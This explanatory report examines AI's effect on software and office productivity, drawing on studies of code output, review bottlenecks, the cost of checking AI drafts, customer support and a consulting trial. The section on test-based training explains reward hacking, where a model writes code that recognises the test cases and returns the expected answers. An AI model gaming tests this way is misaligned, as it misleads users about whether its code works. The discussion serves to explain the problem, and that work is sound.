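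Demirer and colleagues then added up the use each month's new apps got in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on Google's and Chrome's. Total use stayed about the same for Apple and Google and fell for Chrome, where it had already been falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

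The extra apps may be worse, for example because AI makes it worthwhile to publish apps that nobody would have bothered to build before. Or they may be as good as the old ones but unable to attract attention, since people have limited time to spend on their phones and the stores can feature only so many apps. The researchers cannot tell which explanation is right. But they conclude that the new apps brought users little benefit, because an app that suited people better than its rivals should attract at least a few of them.

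That conclusion seems reasonable for the average new app, at least in its first months. But three months is a short time for people to discover an app, and downloads are a crude measure of value. An app that saves forty dentists an hour a day would barely show up in download counts. App store data also leave out software that companies write for their own use or sell directly to other businesses, which is what many professional programmers work on.

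### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model. In this model, every stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and new effort, and plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other. If a team's agents write three times as many changes but its reviewers can still check only ten a day, most of the extra changes will wait for review.

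The important quantity is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Above one, enough of one input can make up for almost any shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which is close to fixed proportions.

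A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what this implies. Let X be the amount of AI-made code and H the amount of human effort spent on reviewing and integrating it, both equal to 1 before AI. Output Y is then:

Y = [0.5X^(-3) + 0.5H^(-3)]^(-1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If human effort stays at 1, the formula becomes Y = [0.5X^(-3) + 0.5]^(-1/3). Doubling the code then raises output by 21%. Raising it to 2.8 times the old amount, which matches the 180% increase in commits, raises output by about 24%. As X grows, 0.5X^(-3) shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 0.5^(-1/3), or 1.26, so more code alone can't raise output by more than 26%.

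Extra human effort raises output far more once code is plentiful. If code (X) is at 2.8, output rises by 24% when human effort (H) stays at 1 and by 80% when it rises to 1.5. A firm in this position would gain more from better reviewing than from a faster coding agent.

The researchers' full model has six stages, from lines of code to releases, and the output of each stage has a weight of 0.75 at the next. Autocomplete more than tripled the lines of code. If AI helps only with writing code, the model implies that this increase leads to about 9% more releases, close to the 10% the researchers measured. Even unlimited code would increase releases by less than 10%, because the gain shrinks at each of the five later stages.

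Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice what the model allows for a tool that only writes code. If the model is roughly right, these agents must also have helped with later stages, for instance by summarising changes for reviewers. A tool's effect therefore depends on where in the process it helps as well as how much work it does.

The model is a good explanation of why gains shrink, but a poor basis for predicting how far output can rise. The researchers chose the elasticity and the weight to fit five numbers, all from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022, and assumed that both values are the same at every stage. They held human effort fixed, although a programmer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. They describe the model as highly stylised and the estimate as suggestive. The limit also varies widely with the elasticity. In the simplified version,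 unlimited code could add at most 26% to output with an elasticity of 0.25, 100% with 0.5 and 700% with 0.75, and there is no limit at 1 or above.

### Finished work at 718 firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) looked for the same pattern inside companies, using a measure of output that doesn't depend on how often a team publishes. Their data come from Jellyfish, which makes software that tracks engineering teams' work, and cover 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Many of these firms list each piece of work, such as a bug to fix, as an "issue" in a program called Jira. The team marks an issue as resolved once the code is in use, so the number of resolved issues is a better measure of finished work than the number of pull requests.

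Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilots take some firms much longer than others. This let Chen and Stratton compare adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Autocomplete and chat assistants had smaller effects, of which only a 9% increase in commits was statistically significant.

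The number of resolved issues rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increase was not statistically significant. The estimate rules out an increase of more than 12%. An increase of 8%, for example, would fit the data and be valuable to most firms, so agents may have helped. But resolved issues grew much less than the amount of code.

To check whether firms were taking on bigger issues, which would hide an increase in output, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time did not change. They also counted completed "epics", which are whole projects or features, and found no significant increase.

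Much of the gain seems to have been lost in code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This suggests that agents added to reviewers' work both by producing more changes and by producing changes that needed more correction. Hiring more reviewers would help with both problems, but better code would help only with the second.

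Chen and Stratton found no detectable effect of agents on employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise, ruling out only a fall of more than 13.8%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research by Federal Reserve economists who found that the number of software engineers in the United States is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI. A slowdown of that size could easily go unnoticed in Chen and Stratton's data.

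The comparison covers whole firms, including engineers who rarely or never used the agents. It therefore measures what a typical firm gained from adopting agents, which could be much less than a firm would gain if everyone used them heavily.

### A company that set out to double its pull requests

One software company came close to that situation. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

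The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself made little difference. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as the developer used it more.

AI may not explain all of the doubling, since something else at the company could have raised everyone's numbers. After allowing for changes that affected all developers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by about 1.5. This estimate is still uncertain, because productive developers may use AI more. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI give average increases of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero.

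An official target also gives people a reason to inflate the count. But developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance, and longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues take this as evidence that developers were not inflating the count, but note that it doesn't show how valuable the added code was.

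The company's reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to deal with. The company closed the gap mainly by using AI to review code:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Written comments from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
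| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The usual warning signs of falling quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but much weaker evidence about security holes or code that will be hard to change in two years, because neither would necessarily lead anyone to undo a change within a few weeks.

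He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case. Adopting AI raised pull requests by 44% in projects created since 2022. In older projects, the increase was 12% and not statistically significant.

### A lasting limit or a delay

Narayanan and Kapoor think human work will keep limiting output however good models become. They divide software development into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that a team can vouch for. AI speeds up the building. Deciding depends on what users need and what the organisation wants, and as AI takes over the easier decisions, firms will compete on the harder ones. Somebody must be accountable for delivery, and society can require this by law even if the technical obstacles disappear.

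They also argue that writing code was never the main constraint, citing research in which developers spent from 9% to 61% of their time on it. But if coding takes 9% of the week, making it instantaneous lets a programmer finish about 10% more work, while if it takes 61%, the programmer can finish more than two and a half times as much.

Demirer and colleagues are more hopeful about the later stages and expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. Their results give this some support. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, supervised agents also seem to have helped with later stages, and autonomous agents increased pull requests more than commits. Their data on programmers and Chen and Stratton's data both end in March 2026, so neither study covers the stronger models released from June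 onwards.

Firms may also need time to learn how to use the tools. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 startups, some firms were told how others had reorganised their work around AI. The firms given this information found 44% more uses for AI, which suggests that many firms had not yet worked out where it could help them.

Teams may also be able to make agents' code easier to review. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) examined projects that store written instructions for their AI tools, such as coding standards, alongside the code. Agents sped up work by similar amounts with and without these files. But among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, a standard measure of how hard code is to follow rose by 53% without the files and 27% with them. Careful teams may both write better code and be more likely to write instructions, so the files may not have caused the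 difference.

The best argument that review is only a temporary obstacle is that the company with the target found a way around it within a year. A manager can be accountable for code that another AI has checked, even if no person has read every line. How far a firm can rely on AI review depends on what the software is for. The engineer Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that someone working alone on a program nobody uses yet can review code very differently from a team that maintains an old application.

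However, the company may have bypassed its reviewers by accepting risks it could not yet see. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research in which people judged AI code by whether it looked plausible or passed its tests. It also cites work that found signs of reviewers approving changes with less and less scrutiny. If hidden faults build up, firms will have to bring people back into review and will lose some of the gain in speed.

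The gap between code written and software released will probably narrow, because tools are already reaching the later stages and firms have had little time to adapt. It is less likely to close completely, because even if review became instant and perfectly reliable, somebody would still have to choose what to build, and the extra apps would still need users.

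## Why the cost of checking separates coding from other work

Checking AI-written code takes long enough to delay releases, but in many other jobs checking uses up an even larger share of the time AI saves. A programmer can run a new function and see within seconds whether it gives the right total, while a policy adviser has to read an AI-written memo's sources to check it. This difference affects both how much time a worker saves and how well developers can train a model to do the task.

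### When a draft saves time

Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand. With AI, it takes s minutes to give instructions and c minutes to check the draft, so c is the checking cost expressed in time. A share p of drafts is acceptable, and the worker redoes the rest by hand. The average time with AI is:

s + c + (1 − p)T

AI saves time only if this is less than T, or pT > s + c. Here pT is the time that acceptable drafts save, on average, by replacing work done by hand, and s + c is the time the worker spends on every draft, good or bad.

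In a hypothetical example, a program and a memo each take an hour to write by hand. For both, instructing the model takes 5 minutes and 70% of its drafts are acceptable. Checking the program takes 10 minutes, because it has tests to run and look over, while checking the memo takes 40 minutes, because someone has to read its sources.

| Minutes | Program | Memo |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing | 5 | 5 |
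| Checking | 10 | 40 |
| Redoing by hand (30% of 60) | 18 | 18 |
| Total with AI | 33 | 63 |
| By hand | 60 | 60 |

The model is equally good at both tasks, but it saves 27 minutes on the program and adds 3 minutes to the memo. Even a model whose drafts were always acceptable would save 45 minutes on the program and only 15 on the memo if the worker still checked every draft.

Quick checks also make it worthwhile to ask for another draft instead of redoing a rejected one by hand. If each attempt has the same 70% chance of success, an acceptable draft takes about 1.4 attempts on average. This cuts the average time for the program from 33 minutes to 21, but slightly increases the time for the memo, to 64 minutes. A coding agent can run the tests itself and retry without taking up any of the programmer's time.

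The ten-minute figure applies only if the tests already exist. If the programmer first has to spend half an hour writing them, using AI results in a net loss of 3 minutes on the program too. But the programmer can reuse the tests for the next change, whereas reading the sources for one memo may not help with the next.

Good tests lower c but lower s much less. *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a 2026 paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, argues that people still have to specify whatever is new about a task even when checking is fully automatic. A failed test shows that an answer is wrong, but somebody still has to decide what the right answer is.

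*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's study of models on professional tasks, uses nearly the same formula, with the model's running time in place of the time spent on instructions. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced its attempts 90 times faster than the experts, but graders preferred its work to the expert's only 39% of the time. If experts review every attempt and redo the tasks where the model's work loses, they finish 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, they would be slower than without AI.

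Those scores are more than a year old, and the assumption that experts redo every losing attempt from scratch is harsh, since a draft can be worse than an expert's and still be usable. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the opposite extreme, in which faulty drafts take no time to fix, and finds a speed-up of 3.6 times with GPT-5. If experts still spent 109 minutes on each review, even a model that produced perfect work instantly could not raise the speed-up above 3.7 times.

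### Mistakes that pass the check

The calculation so far leaves out mistakes that checking misses. At $100 an hour, the 27 minutes saved on each program are worth $45. If AI also leads to one extra undetected error per hundred programs, and each such error costs $5,000, the errors cost an average of $50 per program. The firm then loses an average of $5 per program.

Lijo suggests reporting a *break-even defect cost*, which is the time saved per task divided by the number of extra undetected errors per task. Here it is 27 minutes divided by 0.01, or 45 hours of work, worth $4,500. A firm can compare that figure with what its own mistakes cost. Fixing a wrong colour on an internal web page costs far less, but a flaw in a payment system could cost far more, so the same time saving may be worthwhile for only some of a company's work. The measure counts only extra errors because people also make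 mistakes without AI. A tool that catches enough of those mistakes could lower the total.

How long should someone spend checking? *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a 2026 paper with a formal model of the question, assumes that the obvious errors are cheap to find, while deeper checks require redoing a calculation, consulting outside sources or calling in an expert. Lijo uses a simpler assumption from the mathematics of searching for lost objects. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

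1 − e^(−V/κ)

κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error in a draft that has one. Suppose κ is 5 minutes, a detected error takes 10 minutes to fix, and an undetected one takes up 600 minutes later. Each extra minute of checking catches about a fifth of the remaining errors, and each catch saves 590 minutes. Another minute of checking is therefore worthwhile as long as more than 5/590 of drafts, or about 0.85%, still contain an undetected error.

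That threshold does not depend on how often the model makes mistakes. A sensible worker checks each draft for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts start out wrong, and for less than a minute if 1% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better model therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until the model is so reliable that checking is no longer worth the time.

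Making checks easier improves both speed and accuracy. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the worker with the 10% error rate checks for 8 minutes instead of 12, and half as many errors get through. A good set of tests helps a programmer largely in this way. The exact figures depend on Lijo's formula, and the result that errors stay constant does not hold under other assumptions about how people find mistakes.

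Trusting the model too much makes work faster but worse under any of those assumptions. In the example, a worker who thinks 1% of drafts are wrong when 10% are saves about 12 minutes on each task, but the extra errors leave a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A worker who is too suspicious by the same factor wastes only 7 minutes. Checking too much wastes far less time than checking too little, but the person who skips the check sees the time saved immediately, while somebody else often suffers the consequences of the mistake.

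Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, a version of Claude Sonnet, which checked short financial briefs against companies' official filings. Each brief had nine figures, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. The instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes of work and a missed error as ten hours. Given the true error rate, the reviewer checked every brief and missed no errors. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review. All the missed errors were in figures it never properly looked up.

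Skipping the check was reasonable given the false 3% figure, because the expected loss was only 18 minutes. The experiment therefore shows the danger of wrong beliefs about reliability more than carelessness by the reviewer. It tested one model that was given explicit time figures, and people may behave differently. Lijo also tried adding a warning to treat the 3% as unverified. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer noted that the figure was unverified but still checked nothing.

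### Training on answers that a program can mark

How easily work can be checked also affects how good the model is before anyone uses it. When developers reward a model for correct answers during training, a program can do the marking if the answers are easy to check. For a coding problem, the model might get a bug report and the project's code, and write many fixes. A program runs the tests on each fix, so nobody has to read the code. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the kind of steps that led to passing fixes.

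Existing software projects supply many problems of this kind. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of coding models, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular projects written in Python, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. According to OpenAI, each problem comes with some tests that fail until someone fixes the bug, and others that should pass both before and after the fix, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. A model's fix counts as correct only if all the tests pass. Developers can turn other projects into training problems in the same way.

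The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei thinks training works best when everyone agrees on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and answers can be ranked from better to worse. A bug fix with good tests meets most of these conditions. Few of them apply to Wei's example of a new diet, eating only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and would take years to evaluate.

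Wei supports the argument by pointing out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of them were easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei also says, benchmarks that are hard to verify rarely become popular, so few results show how quickly models improve at tasks that are hard to verify.

METR has begun to fill that gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest tests of models on work relevant to AI research, including tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests for AI models, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile,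 the length of the tasks they could complete in METR's original set, which was easier to mark, had been doubling every four months.

These results fit Wei's argument, but models are improving at the judgement tasks too. METR rates the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Some of what a model learns from marked problems may carry over to unmarked ones. Developers can also divide an open-ended task into parts and mark some of them automatically. For example, a program can check that a memo's figures add up and that its quotations appear in the sources, though it can't decide whether the advice is wise. It is unclear how far models will improve at judgement tasks, and METR expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

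### What the tests miss

Code can pass its tests and still not be good enough to use. Four maintainers of three popular Python projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, along with human-written fixes that the projects had merged, without knowing which were which. They rejected about a third of the human-written fixes. After adjusting for that strictness, they would still have rejected about half of the AI-written ones. Some of the AI's fixes broke other code or did not solve the problem. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

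The agents that wrote those fixes date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had only one attempt each. A human programmer would have seen the maintainer's comments and tried again, and an agent could do the same, so the refusals don't show that agents can't write acceptable code. But somebody still has to judge qualities the tests don't cover, which makes c in the model larger than the time it takes to run the tests.

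Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests taken from real pull requests often check for one way of making a change, so they reject other working solutions. Such a test penalises good code during training and makes a programmer at work waste time looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

Training a model to pass tests rewards any code that passes, including code that cheats. Suppose a function should calculate the total price of an order, and the tests check two orders that cost $12 and $30. A model can pass by writing code that recognises those two orders and returns 12 and 30. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. SWE-bench hides its tests from the model so that it can't copy the expected answers, but code can still pass hidden tests and fail on cases they don't cover. If developers have trained a model hard to pass tests, the mistakes left in its code will tend to be ones that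 tests miss, so passing tests gives the user weaker evidence that the code is correct.

Security flaws can be hard to find even when software appears to work. Wei writes that anyone can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working, but that is true only of what a visitor can see. On a hotel booking site, for example, changing one digit in the web address might bring up another guest's booking. Every guest can still make, view and cancel a booking, so the site passes all the ordinary tests. To find the flaw, someone has to think of what a malicious visitor might try, and no one can test everything.

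*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026) reviews AI-assisted programming in which developers judge code by running it rather than reading it, and documents security failures in applications already in use. In terms of the model, these developers cut c, the cost of checking, almost to zero and accept more undetected errors. That is reckless for a site that stores passport numbers, though it may be sensible for a birthday party quiz.

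AI can also create checking work for people who never chose to use it. Michels and colleagues describe the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. The project paid people for reporting security flaws. AI made it easy to produce plausible-looking reports, and investigating each one took maintainers so much time that Stenberg closed the scheme after six years. But he also says that skilled people have used AI to find deep flaws in software that no earlier tool had detected.

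Performance varies widely even among the technical tasks inside an AI company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the checks they made on models in training but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model for its users. This gap suggests that a task is not easy for AI just because it involves code. The agents may have done worse on the inference tasks because the results are harder to check, or because the tasks themselves are more difficult.

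The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that models can complete with 80% reliability in tests and in real work. Task lengths estimated from METR's tests are 33 times the figure from OpenAI's internal research and 41 times Google's figure. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier. Others disagree about how to interpret OpenAI's results, and the tasks differ in more ways than how easy they are to mark. But the comparison is a strong reason not to assume that a model will perform as well on a company's own projects as on automatically marked tasks.

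### Easy checks outside coding

If ease of checking matters, AI should also be useful outside programming wherever answers can be checked quickly. Mathematics is the clearest case. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a 2024 blog post, gives the example of differential equations, which describe how quantities change. Solving one can take ingenuity, but checking a solution only requires putting it back into the equation. Suppose a quantity always grows at a rate equal to twice its current size. If an AI proposes e^(2x), anyone who knows basic calculus can confirm that its rate of growth is 2e^(2x), which is twice as large. It doesn't matter much if the AI is often wrong, because a wrong answer takes only a few seconds to rule out.

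Mathematics and coding are also the two fields where, according to Newsroom America's report, this kind of training has driven progress. That supports the idea that the important property is that answers are easy to check, not anything special about computer code.

Some office tasks are similar. A reviewer could look up the figures in Lijo's financial briefs line by line, and checking all nine caught every planted error. The model that wrote the original briefs, a version of Claude Haiku, made no mistakes of its own in 140 of them, so review was unnecessary for this task at the prices Lijo set.

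However, Lijo knew that only because someone had checked the 140 briefs. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of drafts are wrong, someone has to check about 300 and find no errors. An accounts department that produces the same report every day for hundreds of clients can collect that evidence in a week or two. A minister's adviser who writes thirty very different memos a year will probably never have enough evidence to stop checking.

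In law, a single document can need both easy and hard checks. Confirming that a cited case exists takes a moment, though some lawyers have not done so, while deciding whether the case supports the argument can take an hour. Programming also has both kinds. Wei notes that checking someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Most occupations therefore involve both easy and hard checks, and coding is ahead partly because more of its tasks are easy to check.

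### Other explanations for coding's lead

Programming differs from other work in several ways besides checking cost, and any of them could explain part of its lead.

Programming's most obvious advantage is the huge amount of public code. Michels and colleagues report that OpenAI trained Codex, the model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot, on 159 gigabytes of Python code selected from 54 million repositories. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 short programming problems on its first attempt. It learned by predicting code, without rewards for passing tests, so public code was enough to give programming a head start.

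The amount of public code can't fully explain why models are more useful for coding, because there is plenty of public prose too, and models write fluent prose without producing reliable memos. The contents of repositories may matter more than the amount of code. A repository often holds the problem, the attempts to solve it, the reviewers' comments and the tests. There is no comparable public archive of credit reports with the bank's documents and the manager's corrections attached. But this explanation overlaps with how easy the work is to check, because developers use the tests to turn old projects into training problems. Epoch AI warns that models may have seen the answers to SWE-bench problems during training, in which case their scores would overstate how well they do on private code. The gains at Microsoft, though, suggest that the benefit is not limited to public projects.

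Coding may also differ from other work because more of the relevant information is written down. A repository contains much of what a programmer needs to know, whereas the reason a client dislikes a certain supplier may exist only in a colleague's memory. Explaining it to the model takes time, which can cancel out the time saved even if checking is easy. GDPval tested GPT-5 with instructions cut to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. Another possible reason is that programming takes place entirely on a computer, so an agent can do the work as well as advise on it. This clearly separates coding from physical jobs such as plumbing, but it may matter less for office work, since memos and contracts are digital too.

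AI developers are also their own customers. Someone who builds a coding agent can use it the same day, notice its faults and fix them, but is unlikely to notice the faults in a hospital patient's discharge summary. AI companies have a further reason to concentrate on programming, since it can speed up their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines this effect, and Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. These incentives have surely drawn effort and money towards coding. Still, if being their own customers were enough to make agents reliable, OpenAI's agents would probably not fail three quarters of the complex inference tasks, which are central to the company's business.

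Regulation may hold back the use of AI in other fields. In most countries anyone can publish a program, whereas doctors and lawyers need a licence to practise and can lose it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a 2026 paper that compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying it, treats liability and insurance as influences on how much checking is worth paying for. On this view, regulation works partly by raising the cost of checking. A rule that a doctor must read every AI-written letter sets a minimum for c, however good the model becomes. Other rules could be a separate obstacle, because they could prevent people from using AI even when checking costs little. Software for aircraft and medical devices is a useful comparison because it is strictly regulated code. If AI helps there nearly as much as in ordinary programming, regulation is probably not the main obstacle elsewhere.

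Comparing occupations makes it difficult to separate these explanations, because programmers have most of the advantages at once. An experiment within one occupation would be more informative. Lijo's model predicts that making work easier to check reduces both the total time and the number of undetected errors, even if the AI stays the same. A researcher could give one group of policy advisers ordinary AI-written memos and another group the same memos with every claim linked to the passage that supports it. Both groups would have the same AI, background knowledge and rules. If the links saved most of the 40 minutes of reading without letting more mistakes through, the effort of checking would be a major reason why memos lag behind code. If the links made little difference, unwritten context would be a more likely cause.

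## Office work: writing, customer support, consulting and public administration

Office work ranges from customer support, where workers soon learn whether a suggested fix worked, to policy briefings, whose advice may take months to judge. Researchers have measured clear gains from language models on narrow tasks that workers repeat all day. When employers give staff a general assistant and leave them to find uses for it, the gains are much smaller and the evidence much weaker.

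### Short pieces of writing

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a writing trial that Noy and Zhang ran in early 2023, similar to the HTTP server exercise in programming. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, the researchers had a random half sign up for ChatGPT and let them use it on the second one. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

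The control group averaged 27 minutes on the second task. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, or about 40% less time, and produced work that scored 18% higher. The effect of using ChatGPT was probably larger, because a fifth of those with access chose not to use it and some of the control group did. People who had scored poorly on the first task improved in both speed and quality, while those who had scored well only got faster.

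The participants hardly checked ChatGPT's answers. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its answer unedited. About half said they had edited it, but on average they were active for only 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text. Longer editing did not lead to better grades, and the finished work scored no higher than ChatGPT's raw output.

This was a sensible way to do these tasks, which needed clear and persuasive prose but no precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. In most offices, someone would have to check a press release before it went out, and checking half a dozen figures could easily take the 11 minutes that ChatGPT had saved. Noy and Zhang expect the gains in real jobs to be somewhat smaller for this reason, though they think ChatGPT will often still be useful.

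Their follow-up surveys support both expectations. Two months after the trial, 42% of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the control group. Many people therefore found it worth using outside a paid trial. But about a third of those who weren't using it two weeks after the trial said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

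The trial used GPT-3.5, which is now almost four years old. Newer models make fewer factual mistakes and can search the web and read a company's files, so they should be useful for more kinds of writing. The 40% figure is good evidence that AI speeds up short, generic writing, but a poor estimate of how much time office workers save today.

### Customer support

The evidence from customer support is better because researchers have measured months of real work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and helped small businesses in the United States. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of them a tool based on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT.

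The tool followed each chat and suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. The worker could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. Its developers had trained the model further on the company's past chats, along with records of how long each chat took and whether it solved the problem. They gave extra weight to chats by the best workers so that the tool would reproduce habits that are hard to write down, such as when to ask another question before proposing a fix.

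Only two people were available to train staff on the tool, so members of the same team started using it at different times. This let the researchers compare changes in each worker's performance with those of colleagues who did not yet have it. Workers with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour, an increase of 0.30 on an average of 1.97. Their chats were about four minutes shorter on average, and they handled more chats at once. The share of problems solved and customers' satisfaction barely changed.

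The study also shows how much a careless comparison can overstate the tool's effect. Managers decided who got the tool first, and they chose people who were already solving more problems than the rest. The estimated increase in output was 24% after adjusting only for date and location, but 15% after also adjusting for experience and permanent differences between workers.

Less skilled workers gained the most, solving 30% more problems per hour. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled workers gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. This pattern makes sense for a tool that passes on what the best workers already know. Workers also retained some of that knowledge. When a technical fault took the tool offline, those who had been using it still did better than before they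 got it.

The 15% is a gain in output, which three features of the job made easy to achieve. Suggestions were quick to check because they were short and the customer soon found out whether the fix worked. The company assigned each new chat to whoever was free, so workers used the time they saved on one customer to help the next. The company also already counted solved problems and paid bonuses for good results.

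However, the study covered one company, one kind of question and a model from 2020. It tested a tool that advises workers, so it is weak evidence about chatbots that answer customers by themselves, with no worker to catch mistakes. It had no data on wages or on how many people the company needed, so it cannot establish a financial return.

### Consultants and the uneven boundary of ability

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps with harder work, and found one task on which it made results worse. In 2023, the randomised trial assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on how to use it.

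About half the consultants had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market. The job had 18 parts, including listing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Without AI, consultants needed 84 minutes on average to reach the last part. Those with GPT-4 needed 61 minutes, or 65 if they had also taken the course. The AI users completed 12% more of the parts, and human graders scored their answers about 32% higher. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on an earlier test improved the most, but those in the upper half improved too.

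The other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received financial data in a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with people at the company. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. A consultant who pasted everything into GPT-4 would tend to get the wrong brand.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
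|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Rating for coherence (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants with AI were faster, and their answers seemed more coherent, but they were wrong more often. The difference between the two AI groups is small enough to be due to chance. Still, the course did not protect people from the mistake, and may have made them trust GPT-4 more.

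Averaged over both AI groups, GPT-4 saved about 9 minutes per recommendation and made errors 19 percentage points more common. By Lijo's break-even calculation, this was a net saving only if a wrong recommendation took less than about 50 minutes to correct. Investing in the wrong brand would cost a client far more than that work is worth, so the time saved did not justify the extra errors. If the wrong answers were as coherent as the right ones, a partner at the firm could easily have passed them on.

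Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven boundary a "jagged technological frontier". Two tasks can seem equally hard to an expert, yet AI improves performance on one and worsens it on the other. Both tasks in the trial resembled the consultants' normal work, but many of them still relied on GPT-4 where they shouldn't have.

The trial doesn't show how common such tasks are, because the researchers designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would struggle, and adjusted it over several rounds of testing until it did. A model from late 2026 might well notice the details in the interviews, but it would still fail at other tasks, and consultants would have to guess which ones. Programmers have the same problem, but they can often tell from failing tests that a task was beyond the model, while nothing in the brand task alerted the consultants.

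### Who gains from a newer model

A more recent trial suggests that the gains from early models have lasted. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina between September and November 2025. Participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. They had to work through several sources of information and write a reply that explained the cause and proposed a solution. Randomly selected participants were given an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1.

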